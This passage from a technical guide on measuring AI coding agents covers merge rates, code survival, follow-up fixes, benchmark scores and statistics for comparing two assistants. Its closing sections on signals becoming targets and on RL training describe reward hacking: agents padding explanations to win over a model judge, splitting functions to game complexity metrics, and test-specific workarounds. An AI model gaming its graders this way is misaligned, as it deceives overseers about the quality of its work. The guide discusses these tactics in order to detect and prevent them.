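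The number of merged requests per week has no ceiling. It rose 2.4% more among developers who switched than among those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That interval includes a 10% increase, which would matter to most companies, so the title's claim that developers "Did Not Get More Work Done" is stronger than the evidence.

Another problem is that developers merged nearly all their own requests. Someone who opens a request has usually already decided to keep the code, so the merge adds little information. Hua accepts that the estimates are too small if better models mainly produce code that other reviewers prefer, but argues that a merge is still the best public sign that a developer thought the work was good enough to keep.

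The study's best evidence is its data on automated checks, which don't depend on the developer's opinion. About 19% of the requests that ran checks had at least one failure, so there was room to improve. After the upgrades, that share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0).

None of these measures shows how much work went into a request before the developer opened it. Suppose Opus 4.8 needs five attempts and 40 minutes of corrections to write the date library's day-counting function, and Fable gets it right in ten minutes. In both cases the developer opens and merges one good request. The weekly count would rise only if she used the spare half hour to produce more requests. Hua agrees that measuring the time saved would take a randomised trial, but points out that such trials tend to be small and participants often don't use the tool they are given.

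The study may also lack harder tasks. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do, and cites a survey of 132 Anthropic staff in which more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. If so, few of the tasks needed Fable's extra ability, which would explain the flat merge rate. The study would then provide little evidence about teams with harder tasks.

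Alternatively, developers may have given Fable harder tasks and merged the results just as often, a real gain that would not show up in the merge rate. Hua looked for signs of this after the upgrades and found no change in the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features. Those are crude measures of difficulty, because a one-line fix to a payments library can be harder than a long new feature.

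The sample is narrow too. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests name the model in the description. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 active Fable users opened a request with a Claude line, and they may have moved some work to other companies' agents. When Hua reran the analysis on all the requests these developers opened, the effect was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But Fable had written only a small share of those requests, so this analysis could easily miss even a large benefit.

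Hua's study found no detectable change in how often these developers merged their own requests. This is useful evidence against assuming that an 11-point benchmark lead will visibly increase merged work, at least for developers whose requests already nearly all merge. It doesn't show that the models are equally good.

### Comparing two agents by merge rate

A team can avoid most of these problems by assigning its issues to two agents at random. Both agents will then have about the same mix of tasks, repositories and developers. The team should count every attempt, including the ones a developer discards, and use the same time window for all of them. Someone other than the person who ran the agent should decide whether to merge, preferably without knowing which agent wrote the change.

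The main obstacle is the number of requests this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true merge rates *p* and *q*, each agent needs about this many requests:

*n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

Reliably distinguishing a merge rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 350 requests per agent. Distinguishing 95% from 97% takes about 1,500. A team that handles 20 agent requests a week would need about eight months to run even the smaller comparison, and both agents would probably have new versions by then.

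## Following the code after it is merged

A merge rate doesn't measure what happens after a project accepts a change. If the date library's maintainers merge an agent's day-counting function in March, a customer may report a wrong total in April, and a maintainer who has to extend the function in September may not understand it. Five signals measured after the merge can reveal such problems, but a high value for any of them can mean more than one thing.

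| Signal | What a high value can mean |
|---|---|
| Reverts | The code was broken, or the team undoes anything suspicious and investigates afterwards |
| Follow-up fixes | The code had faults, or it had enough users to find them |
| Line survival, the share of added lines that nobody has changed after a given time | The code is sound, nobody uses it, or nobody dares to touch it |
| New warnings from static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it | The code has weaknesses, or the tool objects to harmless patterns |
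| Effort of the next change | The code is hard to work with, or the next task was hard |

Line survival is the most ambiguous of these signals. Suppose three functions in the library go a year without a change: the correct calendar rule, an export to a file format no user has chosen, and an interest calculation so tangled that developers copy it rather than edit it. All three have perfect survival. A good function may have poor survival because users like it and keep asking for additions.

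A low revert rate also needs careful interpretation, because a project that always repairs faults with new patches has no reverts, however many faults it merges. Tracking later fixes as well as reverts, as He and colleagues did at the company they studied, helps to reveal these faults.

### Lines that nobody has changed yet

Most studies end before most of the lines have changed. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and software researchers have borrowed their method, survival analysis.

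Suppose an agent adds ten lines to the date library over several months. Somebody changes one line 10 days after its merge and another 30 days after. Three lines are only 20 days old when the study ends, and the other five stay unchanged for 90 days. Researchers call the three recent lines censored because nobody observed what happened to them after day 20.

The Kaplan–Meier method counts each line for as long as it was observed. On day 10, nine of the ten lines remain unchanged. By day 30, the three recent lines are no longer under observation, and five of the other six remain unchanged. The estimated 90-day survival is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%. Dropping the three recent lines would give 71%, and assuming they survived would give 80%.

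Researchers usually compare two groups with a hazard ratio. If people change 10 of every 1,000 untouched human-written lines on a given day and 12 of every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines, the hazard ratio is 1.2. A value above 1 means that agents' lines change sooner.

### How the measurement decides the verdict

Published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure survival. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025, and analysed them in 88 ways. They treated Devin, which they class as fully autonomous, separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

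They identify nine choices that researchers have to make in such a study. Six of them affect Devin's hazard ratio as follows. The tracking values come from a sample of the lines, so they aren't comparable with the rest.

| Choice | One option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| How to track a line | By its line number: 0.99 | Through moves and renames: 1.29 |
| Which files to keep | All files: 0.39 | No generated or copied-in code: 0.90 |
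| What to count | Each line: 0.90 | Each pull request equally: 1.19; each block of added lines: 1.56 |
| What counts as a change | Any edit: 0.90 | Only edits to the code's structure: 0.85 |
| How long to follow the code | At least 5 months: 0.90 | At least 8 months: 1.70 |
| Which human code to compare with | Any repository: 0.90 | The same repository: 1.06 |

The remaining choices are how to calculate the uncertainty, how to infer why someone changed a line, and how to identify who changed it.

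Devin's lines therefore seem to change at well under half the human rate or 70% faster than it, depending on the method. One pull request causes much of this difference. It added 36,537 lines to the pdfme project, 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. When every line counts equally, leaving out that request moves the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. The eight-month rule also happens to exclude it, which explains the jump in that row better than the longer follow-up does.

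Finding later changes by line number is unreliable. When Rahman checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the changes found this way were real, compared with 99% of those found by following lines through moves and renames. Keeping generated files is also a poor choice, because a build tool that regenerates such a file changes every line in it at once, and people's pull requests contained 96% of the lines in such files.

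The verdict depends most on how uncertainty is calculated. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy a formatting check. A simple analysis counts that one event as 128 independent pieces of evidence. Analysed that way, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 comparisons remained significant, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

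The study found no difference between Devin's code and human-written code within the same repository. But only 31 repositories contained both, so it could have missed any difference smaller than threefold.

The result for the other four agents is more consistent. Their lines lasted longer than human lines in 24 of 44 analyses and shorter in 1, with no clear difference in the other 19. Copilot accounts for most of the longer survival.

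### Whether agents' code needs more repair

Survival counts an improvement and a repair alike. Studies that separate the two come closer to measuring quality.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, July 2026) compares lines of code written by agents and by people within 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed both at similar rates, but they made corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. Agents' code also received more maintenance in projects that merged more work without review, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too.

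Xia and Miller had to infer the purpose of each change, mostly from file types and keywords, with a language model deciding unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, agents' corrective rate was 32% lower than people's with keyword-first labels and 37% higher with a language model's labels, though neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's labels may be better than those keyword-first labels, since they agreed closely with one author's labels (a kappa of 0.94), but that check covered only 100 commits.

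Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for repairs to particular pull requests. Their candidates were fixes that the project merged within 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files, not counting routine ones such as changelogs. People checked a sample of the candidates, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. A person then rechecked some of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that 90% were real repairs.

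Over the same period in the first half of 2025, 3.68% of merges by agents (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of those by people (95 of 4,063) needed a verified fix. Within the same 218 repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is real, but in the raw figures it is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

In the full set of agent merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix, about five times the share with a verified one. Checking the candidates was essential because a script that counted every later fix to the same file would have badly overstated the problem.

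*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from the same period and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The agents rank quite differently by its revert rates than by the rates of verified fixes.

| Author | Reverts within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fixes within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
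| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% (shorter period) |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. This probably has more to do with how reverts and fixes are defined and matched, though its users may also prefer repairing a change to undoing it.

Kraishan's software checked commits to the file that a pull request had changed most, and flagged those whose messages looked like reverts. A flagged commit may undo someone else's work on that file, so files that are edited often will have more flagged commits. This may put Devin at a disadvantage, because in Rahman's data the projects that used it had more contributors than the others (a median of 9 against 4).

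The human baseline came from 810 repositories, in which agents had opened 9,750 pull requests. The Codex revert rate covers 17,756 requests, so at least 8,006 of them came from other projects. If those projects rarely revert anything, Codex would have a low revert rate whatever the quality of its code. Takerngsaksiri's odds ratio and Xia and Miller's comparison both compare code within repositories, so I'd give them more weight in judging whether agents' code needs more repair.

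Kraishan also concludes that agents' code creates no extra maintenance per line. He measures this as follows:

*churn = 100 × (later commits to the most-changed file) ÷ (lines the pull request changed)*

Claude Code has a median of 0.5 on this measure, compared with 5.3 for people. But the measure divides later commits by the size of the pull request, and Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. If a file from a 50-line request and a file from a 500-line request each receive five later commits, the smaller request scores 10 and the larger scores 1. Without the division by size, the difference between Claude Code and people is negligible.

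The two studies' results on security warnings also conflict. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, although the rate was 9.5% for Claude Code's much larger requests. Xia and Miller found that agents introduced more security weaknesses than people did.

Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of pattern in three languages, while Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on the changed files before and after each commit. They also used a separate tool to detect known vulnerabilities in the outside packages a project uses. Simple patterns can also produce large errors. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns matched ordinary import statements and inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before he corrected it.

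### Who makes the repairs

In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the agent that wrote the merged code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to it, and people opened 27.4%. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code.

Both figures can be right, because one covers only fixes and the other covers every kind of change. Suppose developers and agents make 100 later changes to an agent's code, 10 of which fix its mistakes. If the agent makes 7 of those fixes and 5 of the other 90 changes, it makes 70% of the fixes but only 12% of all the changes.

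A fix that an agent opened may still have taken a person a lot of time. A developer might spend an hour tracing a wrong interest payment to the day-counting function and then ask Codex to fix it, and the fix would be recorded as Codex correcting its own work.

Some later changes complete the original work. Rahman read 20 commits in which Devin changed its own earlier code, and 14 continued what the earlier code had started. A team that merges early and corrects later will have more follow-up fixes than one that makes the same corrections during review, even if both end up with identical code.

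### Making an agent extend its own code

Real projects differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of an agent's early decisions. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) therefore had agents write programs from scratch and keep extending them. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own code so far, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the structure. The agent never sees the tests.

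In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code. The agent then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. If every function in the first version assumes Python, each new language will require a lot of rewriting.

The strict score counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score uses only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. If an agent makes only one mistake, at the second of five checkpoints, and never repairs it, its strict score is 20% and its isolated score is 80%.

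Orlanski traced a mistake like this in an earlier version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 was building a server that runs commands, and at the third checkpoint its code rejected plain values that it should have written to JSON files. It passed 93 of 103 tests, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 100. Two checkpoints later the gap was still seven tests, with Opus passing 177 of 187 and Codex passing 184. By then several features depended on the faulty check, and Orlanski judged that restarting from the second checkpoint would take less work than repairing it.

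GPT-5.3 Codex had the opposite problem with a backup tool. It added a check that the new specification required, but older backup schedules lacked the field being checked, so 28 tests from earlier checkpoints failed.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure the structure of the code. Each function gets a mass, based on its complexity (roughly, one plus the number of decisions in it) and its length:

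*mass = complexity × √(lines of code)*

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67.

Agents' programs averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 public Python repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the repositories' histories. The comparison is rough because the agents were writing new command-line tools and web services, while the repositories range from hobby projects to major frameworks.

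The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Poor structure may be part of the reason, but later checkpoints also involve larger programs and may be harder in themselves.

An experiment with prompts gives some reason to doubt that cleaner code, as measured by erosion, makes the next change more likely to succeed. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The baseline was the model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop in score.

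The newest results are on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, an undated page from a company that helps to fund the benchmark. These are some of them:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 |
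| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | $7.91 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | $4.17 | 0.50 |

Astra has the best strict score, but it solved only 32 of the 196 checkpoints, three more than the older GPT-5.5. At its higher effort setting, Opus 5.5 wrote less eroded code, but it cost four times as much and solved three fewer checkpoints. A three-checkpoint difference could be luck. Newer models still can't reliably extend their own programs without breaking something.

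### More code and more releases, but not more downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether the extra code produced with AI reaches users. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

This doesn't show that the extra code was bad. If a project's activity rose by the full 180% and its releases by 30%, each release would contain about 2.2 times as much activity (2.8 ÷ 1.3). The releases might be larger, the developers might be redoing more work, or some of the code might never ship. Downloads depend on how many people need the software and have heard of it, so a correct leap-year fix probably wouldn't attract any.

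The findings show that activity is a poor measure of what users gain. A team that reports 180% more commits as 180% more output is probably overstating the increase by a wide margin.

### What to log

A sensible default is to follow each merged change for 90 days, with a first check at 30. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days arrived in the first week, so serious faults often appear early. But a month is too short to judge how long code survives. In Rahman's data, lines written by agents changed slightly sooner than lines written by people at first, but the pattern reversed about 45 to 60 days after the merge.

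As with review comments, AI-written changes should be compared with people's changes from the same project and months, but here the changes should also be similar in size and type. It's best to choose the comparison group, follow-up period and unit of analysis before looking at any results. It's also best to leave out generated files and count each pull request once, so that a single huge one doesn't determine the result.

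For each merged change, the minimum record is:

- the merge date, the author (including the agent's model and version), the size of the change, and whether anyone else reviewed it
- every revert or follow-up fix, with a link to the change that introduced the fault
- who found the fault, who repaired it, how long that took, and whether it reached users
- how long the next change to the same code took, and how much existing code the developer had to rework first
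- whether anyone uses the feature

The link between a bug fix and the pull request that introduced the bug is the item most easily left out, and it is also the hardest to reconstruct later. A developer who has just fixed a bug usually knows where it came from, so the project can ask for the earlier pull request's number in the description of the fix.

A single team will rarely have enough data to compare fix rates. Reliably detecting a difference between 2.34% and 3.68% requires about 2,500 merged changes per group, by the sample-size formula used for merge rates. But at the higher rate, 200 agent merges would produce about seven follow-up fixes, few enough that a maintainer could read them all and work out which test or review question would have caught each fault.

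## Combining the signals for a particular project

By this stage a team may have an agent's pass rate, the results of stronger tests, an audit of its transcripts, reviewers' decisions, the minutes they spent and a list of follow-up fixes. These rarely all favour the same agent, and someone who picks among them after seeing the results can justify almost any preference. Working in a fixed order helps to prevent that:

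1. Write down the decision. "Which agent should work through our bug backlog for the next three months?" calls for different evidence from "May this agent merge documentation changes without review?"
2. Set the requirements that nothing can offset. They work like a rubric's blockers, except that some apply to the agent as a whole, such as never sending customer data outside the company.
3. Grade the work that meets the requirements on the few qualities the team would pay for, such as readability.
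4. Record unreviewed work as missing, not as clean.
5. Compare agents on the same tasks, in the same harness and with the same reviewers, so that an easier mix of tasks doesn't decide the result.
6. Have experts judge a small random sample, and use their verdicts to correct the cheaper signals.
7. Report a range with every figure.

The way a team counts unreviewed changes can greatly affect the fault rate it reports. Suppose a team merges 100 of an agent's changes, and maintainers review 60 of them and find faults in 6. If the team counts the other 40 as clean, the fault rate is 6%. Among the reviewed changes it is 10%, and the true rate for all 100 could be anything from 6% to 46%. The 10% is a fair estimate only if the maintainers chose the 60 at random. If they chose changes that looked risky, it is probably too high.

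Silence from users is also weak evidence of success. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, used a model to label how the company's software engineers replied to a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Counting every reply that wasn't negative as a success would give a success rate of 80%. Users often move on without comment when the work is right, but they may also do so because they haven't noticed that it is wrong.

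Experts can't read every patch, but they can review a sample and use the results to correct a signal that covers all of them. Suppose a model judge approves 300 of an agent's 500 patches (60%). Maintainers read 50 of the approved patches and accept 35 (70%), then read 50 of the rejected patches and accept 5 (10%). The estimated acceptance rate for all 500 is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, compared with the judge's 60%.

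That estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) of 4.2 percentage points. If the maintainers had read 100 random patches and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 5.0 points, and they would have had to read about 138 patches to get it down to 4.2. So the judge saves some reading even though it is often wrong. Each agent needs its own sample because the judge may be more lenient with one agent than with another.

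### An invented comparison of two assistants

In an invented example, assistants A and B each attempt 200 tasks. The team runs the ordinary tests, then stronger tests and a transcript audit, and sends every patch that passes all three to its reviewers.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the ordinary tests | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| Survives stronger tests and audit | 136 (68%) | 130 (65%) |
| Reviewers accept | 68 (34%) | 78 (39%) |
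| Acceptance as % of the human baseline | 42.5% | 48.75% |
| Review minutes per surviving patch | 30 | 24 |
| Review minutes per accepted change | 60 | 40 |

A leads by ten points on the ordinary tests, and B leads by five on acceptance. The same reviewers accept 80% of comparable human patches, which is the human baseline. Dividing both acceptance rates by 0.8 widens B's lead to 6.25 points, but it widens the uncertainty in the same proportion, so it doesn't strengthen the case for B.

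Reviewers spend 136 × 30 = 4,080 minutes on A's patches to get 68 acceptances, or 60 minutes for each. They spend 3,120 minutes on B's patches to get 78, or 40 minutes for each. If B's reviews also took 30 minutes, each acceptance would take 50 minutes of review, so half of the 20-minute difference comes from B's higher acceptance rate and half from its shorter reviews.

If maintainers would need 50 minutes to write each accepted change themselves, B saves them 13 hours over the 200 tasks, while A adds about 11 hours to their work, even though A has the higher pass rate.

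### How certain the reversal is

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Here it matters a good deal. If the two assistants' results are independent, the standard error of the gap in acceptance is:

*√(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 200) = 0.048, or 4.8 points*

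The 95% confidence interval for B's lead therefore runs from about −4 to +14 points. B may well be better, but the data don't establish this.

Giving both assistants the same 200 tasks usually narrows the interval, because some tasks are hard for everyone and those tasks no longer add noise to the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that anyone comparing models report these paired differences, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as the general practice. The standard error becomes:

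*√(a² + b² − 2rab)*

Here *a* and *b* are the standard errors of the two acceptance rates, and *r* is the correlation between the assistants' results on the same task. If *r* is zero, pairing the results by task does not make the comparison more precise.

Suppose reviewers accept both assistants' patches on 50 tasks, only A's on 18, only B's on 28, and neither on 104. The correlation between the two assistants' results is about 0.5, and the standard error of the difference falls to 3.4 points. The interval for B's lead is now about −2 to +12 points, which still includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap would require about 1,450 tasks per assistant without pairing, by the sample-size formula used for merge rates, or about 710 shared tasks with this much agreement.

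These formulas become unreliable with small numbers, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred tasks. Suppose reviewers accepted both patches on 60 tasks, only A's on 8 and only B's on 18. The usual formula would make B's lead barely statistically significant. But if you treat each of the 26 disagreements as a coin toss and calculate the probability exactly, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

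Tasks from one repository also tend to succeed or fail together. If the 200 tasks come from ten repositories with 20 tasks each, and the correlation between differences within a repository is 0.1, the paired standard error grows by a factor of about 1.7, from 3.4 points to 5.7. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates it to methods for comparing more than two models. Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

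The difference in review time may be more reliable than the difference in acceptance. If review times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the six-minute gap between A and B has a standard error of about 2.5 minutes.

A team doesn't need statistical significance to make a choice. If both assistants cost the same and neither is in use yet, B is the sensible pick because its estimated performance is better on what the team wants, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. A team that already uses A and would spend a month switching should collect more data first.

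### One score or a profile

You could combine the figures into a weighted score or report them separately as a profile. A score makes it easy to choose an agent, and fixing the weights in advance stops anyone from adjusting them to favour a particular one.

But the weights may decide the result. Suppose acceptance gets a weight of *w* and surviving the stronger tests gets the rest:

- A scores 68(1 − *w*) + 34*w*.
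- B scores 65(1 − *w*) + 39*w*.

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.375. A team that gives acceptance a weight of 30% will choose A, and one that gives it 45% will choose B, even though they have the same data and both weights sound reasonable. Someone who sees only the two final scores can't tell how close the decision was.

The best-known argument for a profile comes from research on human developers. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) calls it a myth that one measure can capture a developer's productivity. SPACE stands for five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow.

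Forsgren and colleagues recommend measuring at least three dimensions and including some direct evidence of people's experience, such as a survey. A team that already counts commits learns little more by counting pull requests, since both measure activity. When many developers began working from home during the pandemic, some activity measures rose while other evidence showed that some of them were close to burnout.

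For a coding agent, performance might mean the share of patches that pass stronger tests and the rate of follow-up fixes, while efficiency might mean review minutes per accepted change. Satisfaction could mean whether reviewers think they can keep up. These measures are useful together partly because improving one can worsen another. If review time halves, the agent's patches may have become clearer, or reviewers may have stopped reading them. A later rise in follow-up fixes would suggest the second explanation.

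A profile should also be kept short, because a long one lets each reader pick a favourite figure. It needs some evidence that its figures measure what their names suggest. Bean and colleagues define this property, construct validity, as how far a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. They advise measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, but accept that a combined measure can help when no single one is adequate.

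*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two tests from social science that a team can apply to its own signals. Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree with one another. Discriminant validity means that they agree less well with measures of something else. If the patches with high rubric scores are also the ones maintainers accept, the team has some reason to trust the rubric. If the scores correlate more strongly with patch length than with acceptance, the rubric is probably rewarding length.

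Low agreement between signals isn't always a fault. Passing the tests and being easy to maintain are different qualities, so a weak correlation between them is a reason to keep them separate rather than discard one. Most teams would probably do best to publish the profile, apply the requirements, and calculate a score only for the decision at hand, showing the weights beside it so that others can change them.

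### The same results for two projects

Suppose a team is building a prototype that it will show to investors and then delete. The team only needs patches to pass the ordinary tests, because a wrong patch would take ten minutes to fix and nobody will maintain the code. By that standard, A has 160 usable patches and B has 140. That ten-point gap has a standard error of 4.3 points, so A's lead is reasonably clear even without pairing.

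The prototype team should still ask why 24 of A's passing patches failed later. If A copied published fixes, it will probably do worse on the prototype's new features. If its patches only mishandled unusual inputs, the team can fix any patches that cause trouble.

The payments library discussed earlier needs a different judgement. Its maintainers require a patch to pass the stronger tests and the audit, and two of them must approve anything that changes an amount of money. They also give heavy weight to faults that get through, counting each as, say, 40 hours of work to find and correct the affected accounts.

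The most informative numbers for the team are the counts of patches that passed the ordinary tests but failed the stronger checks. A had 24 (12% of the tasks) and B had 10 (5%). The seven-point gap has a standard error of 2.8 points. Because the team is looking at several differences at once, one may stand out by luck, but this gap is stronger evidence than the gap in acceptance.

The stronger tests caught those patches, so the maintainers should worry about similar ones that the tests missed. If all 34 were wrong and the tests catch 80% of wrong patches, about 6 wrong ones remain among A's passing patches and 2.5 among B's. If reviewers catch half of these, about 3 from A and 1.25 from B reach customers.

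| | Prototype | Payments library |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Ordinary tests pass | Stronger tests and audit, plus two approvals for money |
| Cost of each fault that gets through | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| Total cost of A's faults | 5 hours | 120 hours |
| Total cost of B's faults | About 2 hours | 50 hours |
| Choice | A | B, with full human review |

For the prototype, A's faults take about three hours longer to fix than B's, but A completes 20 more tasks, which would take a developer about 17 hours at 50 minutes each.

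For payments, the estimated time lost to A's faults exceeds the 68 hours that reviewers spend on all its patches. The catch rates are guesses, and a maintainer who disagrees with them can substitute others. B would still win this comparison if it let through twice its estimated share of faults.

The payments maintainers might also want to let B merge small changes by itself if fewer than 1 in 100 contain a serious fault. These results can't support that, because even if a careful inspection of all 78 accepted changes found no serious faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require inspecting about 300 changes and finding none. The ordinary standard-error formula would mislead the maintainers because it gives an error of zero whenever the sample contains no faults.

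### When the signals disagree

A disagreement between signals often shows where one has failed. *Merged, Not Measured*, a recent study of changes that agents proposed to make software run faster, re-ran 30 of these changes after projects had merged them. Nine gave no significant speed-up or made the software slower. The study included only changes that could be run, so 30% isn't a reliable rate for all such merges. It also found no association between merging and the tests or measurements that came with a change. Maintainers had rarely asked for evidence of a speed-up, so a merge isn't proof of one.

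These are some common conflicts and the check that is most likely to explain each one.

| What you see | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High pass rate, low acceptance | Weak tests, poor code quality or strict reviewers | Sort the refusals by reason, and have the same reviewers judge human patches |
| Low pass rate, high acceptance among failed patches | Tests that demand one particular solution | Read the failing assertions against the issue |
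| High merge rate, little recorded review | Developers merge their own agents' work | Blinded review of a random sample |
| Few comments, long reviews | Code that is hard to follow, or reviewers who repair it themselves | See who wrote the later commits, and ask the reviewers |
| High acceptance, many follow-up fixes | Hurried review, or heavy use that exposes more faults | Compare with human changes to the same code |
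| Judge's scores rise, acceptance stays flat | The agent has learned what the judge likes | Regrade with a different judge, and compare patch lengths |
| A claimed improvement that users don't notice | Nobody measured it, or few people use the feature | Re-run the measurement, then check usage |

If the next check doesn't resolve the conflict between the signals, the team should report the conflict instead of averaging the signals. An agent with a high pass rate and a low acceptance rate could get the same average as one with middling results on both.

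### When a signal becomes a target

Signals that work well in an evaluation can stop working once somebody's pay or an agent's training depends on them. Merge rate is the easiest to inflate. Suppose an agent opens 20 pull requests with difficult fixes and maintainers merge 10. If it also opens 80 that correct spelling mistakes and maintainers merge 76, its merge rate rises from 50% to 86%, but the project still has only 10 difficult fixes and maintainers have 80 more requests to read.

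This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager may ask for a higher merge rate, and developers may respond by no longer giving the agent hard tasks. Even a good measure of code structure has inputs that an agent can change without improving the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues mention in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model may split code into artificially small functions to do well on a complexity metric. Splitting functions this way would also lower the erosion score in SlopCodeBench, which counts only functions above a certain complexity.

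A model judge is a tempting target because it responds to so many things besides quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its score as a sum:

*judge's score = true quality + bias + noise*

Asking the judge several times and averaging its answers reduces noise but not bias. If the judge gives higher scores to longer explanations, an agent can raise its score by lengthening its explanations, which may be easier than writing better code.

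### Training agents on rubrics and reviews

This problem is worst in reinforcement learning, a method used to train coding agents. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, so `year != 1900` gets the same reward as the real calendar rule.

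In 2025 and 2026, researchers began adding rubrics and review-like judgements to coding rewards. The reward normally has to be a single number, but *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) points out that software has competing goals that are hard to reduce to one.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi did this for its MiMo models. The model attempts each task 16 times. A grading agent then reads all the attempts together, inspects the repository and can run its own checks. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria, weighted 30% for the approach, 25% for precision, 20% for keeping the change small, 15% for avoiding side effects and 10% for consistency with the rest of the code.

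The grader sorts patches into three tiers before applying the weighted score. A workaround for particular tests puts a patch in the bottom tier, however good its style is. A patch that relied on a leaked answer counts as a failure.

The tier and rank determine how much credit a patch gets. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the leap-year task pass. Training on tests alone gives each passing patch a credit of 0.75 (its reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.25). Xiaomi's method multiplies that by a quality factor, then scales the results so the total credit stays the same.

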